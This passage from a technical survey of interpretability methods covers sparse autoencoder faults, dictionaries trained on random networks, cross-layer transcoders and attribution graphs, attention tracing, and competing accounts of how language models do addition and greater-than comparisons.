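Here ε is the remainder that the SAE fails to rebuild. Every feature becomes a node, and ε becomes an error node. Attribution patching then estimates how much each node matters. If g is the gradient of the task score with respect to x, and a prime marks values on the counterfactual prompt, the estimates are

feature j: (z_j′ − z_j)(g · d_j)

error node: g · (ε′ − ε)

Suppose that replacing "Paris" with "France" in the earlier example reduces the city feature from 2.0 to 0, leaves the France feature at 0.5, and removes the remainder. If g = (1, 0.5, 4), the estimated effect is −2.0 × (0.8 + 0.3) = −2.2 for the city feature, 0 for the France feature, and 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2 for the error node. The remainder had only 1.6% of the squared length, but it accounts for 35% of the total estimated effect because later layers are sensitive to its direction.

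The researcher keeps the nodes with the largest effects and estimates the effect of each link in a similar way, multiplying the change in the earlier feature by its influence on the later one and by the later one's influence on the score. Leaving out the error nodes would make a circuit look unfaithful even if the search had chosen the right features, because part of every activation would be missing. Keeping them preserves the behaviour, but the circuit then includes nodes that nobody can label.

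A feature circuit can separate two signals that pass through the same head, which a circuit of whole heads cannot. Learning a dictionary doesn't require a task, but feature circuits lose part of this advantage because searching for a circuit requires one. Farnik and colleagues therefore class such searches as supervised.

### Splitting, absorption and other faults

A list of features is useful only if its entries match units the model uses, and the training objective does not guarantee this. A larger dictionary can replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, it might have separate features for European and Asian cities instead of one for cities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that an SAE can split one of the model's features and still score well on the usual evaluations. The number of nodes in a feature circuit may therefore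 depend on the dictionary's size as well as the model's structure.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 at the token "short". Two separate features add 2λ to the penalty. One merged feature along the diagonal rebuilds the same vector with strength √2 and adds only 1.41λ. Training can therefore favour a "short" feature that has absorbed the first letter, while the "starts with S" feature stays off at that token. The "starts with S" label still fits nearly all the words that activate its feature, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect the feature to activate on "short". TopK creates a similar incentive, since a merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two. Farnik and colleagues cite evidence of absorption in practice from Chanin and colleagues,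 and consider it unlikely to be a property of the model's own computation.

Some features are never active. A feature whose score never passes the selection rule receives no gradient through the rule, so ordinary training cannot make it active. These dead features waste capacity, but they can be rare. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was active on fewer than one token in a million, and found that 0.1% of the features in their fully trained SAEs were dead.

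An SAE's settings also affect how consistently its features respond to paraphrases. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, then measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the rate fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size changed the rate by only about 0.02.

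The reason seems to be that many features score close to the cutoff. In the largest dictionary at k = 128, the last score inside the top k and the first one outside it differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of cases, so a slight change of wording could swap them. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Reconstruction error fell as k grew, so choosing k by that measure would have favored the less reliable features. Some of the losses may be legitimate, because a rare feature can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding a training objective that keeps rare features' scores above those of their competitors. This raised the rate at which rare features stayed active under paraphrase by about 9 percentage points.

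Enlarging a dictionary can make its features more or less reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the share of features that almost never reappear when training starts from a different random seed. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, this share fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M. Longer training reduced the share at first, but it levelled off above zero.

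A dictionary's contents also depend on how often each concept occurs in the training text. To study this with known features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries in larger ones), explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

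They then gave the features very unequal frequencies, which is closer to real text. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK's success in the easier case shows that the directions could be found, so the other three failed because of how they were trained. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike the concepts in a language model. Explained variance did not reflect this difference in recovery, which is worrying for users of SAEs. The results also mean that a feature's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, especially if the concept is rare.

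### Dictionaries for random networks

If features reveal what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should do visibly worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

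- the trained model;
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens at the input) and the output matrix keep their trained values;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

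Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 times as many features as dimensions on 100 million tokens. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama-3.1 70B to label them and to score the labels by fuzzing. Labels for the trained and random models received similar scores, far from those of the control. The result held when they changed k or the dictionary size, or trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens. For Pythia-1B, they also tried dictionaries with only twice as many features as dimensions and k = 4. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the larger dictionaries did, but their labels scored about as well.

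For example, a feature from one of the random networks is active on the word "small", and its label, about adjectives that describe size, fits reasonably well. Every occurrence of "small" enters the network as the same vector, and random weights do not erase that regularity. If x = Σ_j a_j f_j is a sparse sum of directions f_j, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = Σ_j a_j (W f_j), a sum with the same sparse strengths but new directions. An SAE can then recover structure that was already in the text or the embeddings. The control removes this structure from the embeddings because a word no longer has a fixed vector. Real networks also have nonlinearities, but experiments with small random MLPs suggested that these may increase the apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the result in transformers.

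They did find a difference between the trained and random models that the label scores did not reflect. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary, which is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as it responds to more. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so most of the random models' features responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained version of Pythia-6.9B had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An early version of the paper concluded that SAEs give limited insight into learned computation. The current version makes the weaker claim that a high average label score is not enough evidence that a dictionary has found complex, learned features.

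Farnik and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, replied with a different training objective. They train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and penalise the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. This pushes each output feature to depend on few input features. The resulting links between features were much sparser in trained models than in randomised ones, so the links may reflect learning even where the labels do not. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and their method covers only one MLP layer at a time.

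Two papers from 2026 extend this check. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated it on GPT-2 and again found that features of a random model can have high label scores. The features did not reappear when they retrained the SAE, which suggests reproducibility as an additional test. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

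The third version came close to a normal SAE. With about 160 active features per token, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. In the BatchTopK design, its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room for learning. A direction that far from its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some learned direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts are the cleaner comparison, and they explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

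## Attribution graphs: tracing one output through a replacement model

A sparse feature circuit shows how features affect one another, but finding one starts with a task and a set of counterfactual prompts. Researchers can build an attribution graph from a single prompt. They pick a token the model might output next and compute how the features active on that prompt combine to produce it.

Supporters value the method mainly as a source of hypotheses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, repeated and extended the original work in 2025. They argue that the mechanisms inside language models are often surprising and hard to guess, so researchers have to look at the data with as few assumptions as possible before they have anything specific to test. They compare this step to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped to inspire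 the theory of evolution.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a further advantage of transcoders over SAEs for building circuits. With SAEs, the MLP layer's nonlinearity lies between an input feature and an output feature, so the effect of one on the other depends on which other features are active. Transcoders replace the MLP layer, and the direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product on a given prompt. Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, but it is done only once per model, and the same features can be used for any prompt.

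### Building the replacement model

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is what the MLP in layer ℓ reads, m(ℓ) is what it writes, and z(ℓ) holds the strengths of the features in that layer, then

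z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

m̂(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k)

Training minimises the squared difference between m̂ and m, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. For a feature of strength z whose output directions have a combined length n, the penalty is λ tanh(cnz), where λ and c are constants. The penalty rises with z and then levels off near λ, so, unlike the standard SAE penalty, it does little to shrink features that are already strong.

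A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation because each of its features can write to many layers. A model often has to rewrite the same information in successive layers, because the residual stream grows and the information would otherwise become too small a part of it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT needed only Copenhagen features in layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the shorter path may misrepresent the model. The Copenhagen example also contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which does not appear in the CLT's graph. If the original model uses such a chain, the CLT reaches the same result by a different mechanism.

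Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The full replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP layer and leaves the attention layers as they are. With the largest CLT for the research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor substitute for it. Errors also compound, because small errors in early layers give later transcoders inputs unlike those they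 were trained on.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and store its attention weights, MLP outputs and normalisation denominators (the numbers a transformer divides the stream by before passing it to a layer). In the local model they hold the attention weights and denominators fixed. At every layer and position they also add the CLT's prediction error, m(ℓ) − m̂(ℓ), as a constant. These constants become the graph's error nodes.

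The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only because the constants make the outputs match. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP output is 5.0 and the CLT predicts 4.4, so the error node adds 0.6. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, the true error may become 0.2 or 1.5, but the local model still adds 0.6. *Circuit Tracing* compares this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

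### Edges, influence and pruning

A graph has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

where z_s is the source's strength and w(s→t) measures how far the source's output direction lines up with what the target reads. If the two are at different positions, the output direction first passes through one or more attention heads. Take a source feature with strength 4 and output direction (0.5, 1), and a head that puts attention weight 0.5 on its position and copies the direction unchanged. The vector (0.25, 0.5) arrives. If the target's encoder weights are (1, 0.5), then w = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With many heads and layers between them, w adds up all such routes.

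Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators makes every step between the two features linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its score before JumpReLU.

Most effects pass through several features. To measure a node's total influence, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. With these shares in a matrix A, the influence over paths of any length is

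B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Because of the absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This reduces the nodes about tenfold and the edges about 500-fold, but often leaves hundreds of nodes.

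The researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The team merged them because only the word's first letter matters here. Grouping compensates for feature splitting. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. The team tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the cases they needed. The boxes in a published diagram therefore reflect the researchers' judgement of which differences between features matter for the prompt.

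### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" through Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the graph, features for Texas activate features labelled "say Austin", which promote the word "Austin". Other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. The graph suggests that the model recalls the state and then its capital, and also uses a shortcut that skips the state.

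The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They treat all error nodes as one and include only two input tokens.

| Node | Incoming edges | Share of input from features and tokens | Influence on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | "Dallas" 3, error node 1 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| "Say Austin" feature | Texas 2, "capital" 2, error node 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Austin" logit | "say Austin" 3, "Dallas" 1, error node 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

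"Dallas" has an influence of 0.20 through the shortcut and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.18 through Texas, or 0.38 in total. "Capital" has 0.24 and the error node 0.38.

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes, here (0.38 + 0.24) / 1.00 = 0.62. The graph's completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, and averages these shares with the nodes' influence as weights: (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.75) / 1.84 = 0.79. An error that enters at the Texas feature lowers the replacement score along the whole path, whereas for completeness it counts against the Texas feature only. (Unlike circuit completeness, both scores are better when high.)

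Long paths therefore lower the replacement score more. If errors supplied a fifth of every node's input, 0.8² = 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 0.8⁴ = 41% after four. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Both scores can be computed for the full or the pruned graph. The Anthropic team deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams, which often leave out necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a math problem".

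To test the Texas step, a researcher changes the Texas features in the original model and observes the output. With the invented numbers, setting them to zero lowers the "say Austin" feature from 5 to 3 and the "Austin" logit from 5 to 3.8. The Anthropic team usually reverse a feature's sign instead, because setting it to zero often doesn't change the prediction. That would lower the logit to 2.6, if "say Austin" stays above its threshold. The model might still answer "Austin" because of the shortcut, so an unchanged answer would not refute the graph. A sharper test would replace the Texas features with California features. If the state is a real intermediate step, the answer should move toward "Sacramento".

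Such a test is useful mainly for checking whether the effect of an intervention reaches the output. With attention frozen, the direct effect of the Texas features on "say Austin" is nearly certain to appear, because the edge between them was computed from the same weights. The team also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

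They did find the expected pattern on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Its graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general and another from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly lowered the "basketball" logit but had a smaller effect on the other path's features, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

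In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test for the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MLP activations as nodes. When they zeroed a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. Their system had formed and labelled this group automatically, although a person still chooses the number of groups. The system clusters nodes by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote, then has one language model write descriptions and another score them. On eight groups that people had assembled earlier, its descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65).

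### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders cannot recompute graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku because it is closed. The joint replication used the open models Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2. Much of it relied on a free library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, so the replication was not fully independent, but separate groups wrote their own code and trained their own transcoders.

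Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In Llama 3.2 1B, some features mark the end of a clause, which matters in a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause ("the file was discarded"). Altering these features changed how the model continued. Other results were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The researchers could not tell whether the models use such rough rules or the transcoders had split up a single rhyme feature.

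They also compared transcoder designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, using 260 test prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically higher, when at most a few hundred features were active per token. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a skip connection (a linear connection from input to output) to the per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but did not clearly improve their replacement scores on GPT-2. On Llama it helped somewhat, though less than switching to a CLT.

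In one experiment, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further so that the full replacement model's output would match GPT-2's more closely. The KL divergence between the two outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation can be traced to the input, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Later open tools have made CLTs more accessible. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for this model and GPT-2. Larger models take far more compute. *Circuit Tracing* estimates about 3,800 processor-hours for a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

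Lindsey and colleagues single out three limits. First, transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information and not its shape. The researchers suspect that this is why graphs for addition show lookup tables and no helix. Second, a graph records how the model handled only one prompt, so it can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores capitals in general. Third, in many cases error nodes take up so much of the graph that they block the tracing. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which Claude refuses a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from.

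Another limit is that graphs show only active features, while a model may give an answer because some feature stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active unless features for a known person suppress them. The Anthropic team found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, and they expect such pairs of prompts to be important in much future work. So the method needs no counterfactual prompt when active features produce the answer, but to explain the role of an inactive feature, researchers have so far had to choose a comparison or already have a hypothesis.

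### What frozen attention leaves out

In the edge example above, halving the attention weight would halve the edge. The graph takes that weight from the original run without explaining why it has that value. This matters little when the computation of interest happens in the MLP layers, but the Anthropic team acknowledges that the graph can be useless when that computation happens in attention.

The paper's own example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, and circuit analysis had already explained this kind of copying with induction heads. A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. The graph shows that the answer "B" comes from the "B" in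 the list of options, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the score between a query position q (the one that attends) and a key position k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs write x_q and x_k as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

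score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for biases and errors

Each term gives the contribution of a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head, so the researchers sort the terms and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry a given edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and its attention part can be split by head. However, this method loses the linear effects through MLP layers that were the reason for using transcoders, and an edge may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

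For "Aunt Sally", the important heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads took over, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

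Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour first and then compares, as they had expected. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". Supporters of the method hope to find mechanisms like this without starting from a hypothesis.

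In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, but error nodes hide how the model computes those features. A high score also does not by itself explain high attention, because all positions share a fixed total of attention, and each position's share depends on the scores at the others. The method computes those scores too, but researchers still have to search through them by hand to find out why another position received less attention.

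Other groups change the units used to analyse attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a sparse replacement for attention layers, called Lorsa, which is meant to separate behaviours that ordinary heads mix together. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both Lorsa units and transcoder features as nodes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query and key space into interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score they leave unexplained. These methods are not yet standard. *CLT-Forge*, for example, still freezes attention and lists its inclusion as future work.

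In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) alter the language model instead, training it further with a penalty on the number of attention links while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. With so few links left, researchers can trace an edge in an attribution graph to a handful of heads. But the graph describes the retrained model, which may not reach its answers in the same way as the original, even though their losses are similar.

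## Addition, greater-than and two-step recall: where the accounts differ and where they agree

Researchers have applied more than one of these methods to three simple tasks. The accounts of addition come from several models, which makes them hard to compare. Both accounts of greater-than are of GPT-2 Small, so a difference between models cannot explain why they disagree. Two methods gave much the same steps for recalling a state capital, in two different models.

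### Addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the way GPT-J represents a single number. They ran the model on every whole number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating waves, to the residual stream after the first layer. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the residual stream at the number a as

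helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is a line and each cosine-sine pair is a circle, which makes nine entries in all. They included the period of 100 partly because our number system has base 10.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. The total is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. With a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 61.2 + 90 = 151.2 degrees is the position of 42 itself. A network could compute the new position with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

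The evidence that GPT-J encodes numbers as a helix is strong. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a summary by principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit anything. The helix may not be the whole code, though, because the principal components did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

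In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-entry helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last position's activation better than 27 principal components did. The middle step has the weakest support, because they showed that the helix for the sum appears in layers 14 to 18 but could not isolate the trigonometric computation that is supposed to produce it. They also note that some small networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm.

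Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, using all four arithmetic operations and numbers up to 1,000. A linear classifier could read the answer from the last position only from layer 16, so they examined the MLP layers from there up. They patched one MLP activation at a time and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the neurons that were important for each operation were important only for that operation.

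Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and checked which number tokens its output direction promotes. Some neurons respond to a pattern in both operands and promote answers that fit it. Others respond to one operand and seem to pass information to later layers. An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the rule. It classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little. As a causal test, they ablated the neurons of one rule at a time and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on those that don't. They concluded that an unordered combination of rules explains most of the model's accuracy.

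Both teams report similar results for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model cannot be the only reason they disagree. They may partly be describing the same neurons at different stages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled a neuron's input, before the nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues classified its output. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (s − 2)), where s is the sum. The input is 1 for sums ending in 2, 0.81 for sums ending in 1 or 3, and lower for all others. If the nonlinearity removes everything below 0.9, the neuron is active only for sums ending in 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that this neuron reads a circle with a period of 10, while Nikankin and colleagues would say that it applies a rule about the last digit.

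This does not settle whether the rules all depend on one shared intermediate result, the helix for the sum. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a robust algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one. But Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence for Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that their algorithm may be one of several that a model combines. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in their other two models, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different, gated design. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, a close relative, so differences between the models may still explain some of the contrast between the two papers' main results.

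*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and *Circuit Tracing* use attribution graphs to give another account of addition, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Anthropic's 18-layer research model. They describe lookup-table features, each of which corresponds to particular combinations of inputs. For example, a feature might be active when one number ends in 7 and the other in 5, and promote sums ending in 2. Other features track the tens digit or the rough size of the sum. The graphs do not seem to show a helix.

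Outsiders can't check whether Haiku also has a helix. However, Arora and colleagues found units similar to these features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using a transcoder. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and used gradients to estimate how much each MLP activation contributed to the output. They then calculated the probability that a neuron's contribution is higher on a random sum with a given last digit than on a random sum without it. A neuron whose contribution is unrelated to the digit would score 0.5. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which separates the sums equally well in the opposite direction. One neuron in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Neurons for the tens digit had noisier patterns and may track the approximate sum instead.

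The same search covered remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. It found dedicated neurons only for 2 and 5, and the scores for 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to chance. This fits the helix, whose four periods include 2, 5 and 10, but a table of last digits would give the same result, because the last digit alone determines a number's remainder after division by 2 or 5. The search also depends on gradient estimates, which are weaker evidence than ablating the neurons.

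The schoolbook method, which carries from the ones to the tens, is the only one of these hypotheses that its authors tested and could not confirm. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in the residual stream, at the second number and at the last position. In Llama-3.1 8B, the most accurate method learned directions using the algorithm's predictions as training targets, and it reached 65%. Choosing among the vector's ordinary coordinates reached 58%, choosing among SAE features 55%, and swapping the whole vector 45%. Mueller and colleagues think tokenisation probably explains why Gemma-2 2B did worse, since only Llama treats a multi-digit number as a single token.

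Neither the helix nor a collection of rules needs a carry. Rotation on the circle with a period of 100 gives 42 directly. With rules, an estimate between 38 and 47 and a last digit of 2 also leave only 42. The poor result for the carry therefore gives little reason to prefer either account. That result also doesn't rule out a carry in nonlinear form. On the circle with a period of 10, a carry means that the total has passed a full turn, and the final position of 72 degrees doesn't record that.

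| Account of addition | Models | Inputs | Evidence that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and rotation | GPT-J in detail; Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B | Sums of two numbers below 100 | Inserting a fitted helix restores most of the answer's logit; nobody has isolated the rotation |
| Rules in neurons | Llama3-8B in detail; Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J | Four operations; numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | About 200 neurons per layer keep most of the behaviour; ablation of one rule's neurons at a time |
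| Lookup-table features | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model; similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | One sum per graph; 10,000 sums for the neurons | Effects between features in the graph; gradient estimates for the neurons |
| Carry variable | Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B | Sums of numbers with up to two digits | Swaps match the algorithm in 65% of cases at best in Llama, and at chance in Gemma |

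### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien used interventions to find a circuit for choosing a later year, in which the MLP layers do much of the computation. They also calculated how strongly single neurons promote or suppress each possible end year for each possible start year. The neurons they describe suppress years before the start year and promote years after it, and together they produce the comparison.

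*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a second attempt on the same model and task. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers and about 79 active per token. They built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely end years. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with other start years to see how these features behave.

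They measured each feature's effect in nearly the same way as in the earlier study. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so they summed its output directions across those layers, multiplied the sum by the feature's strength, and took the dot product with the vector for each end year. The table lists some of the features they singled out.

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it promotes |
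|---|---|---|
| Large numbers (layer 8) | Almost any | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| A narrow range | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30; it suppresses larger ones |
| A single start year | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low years, which is often wrong |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |
| Next number | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

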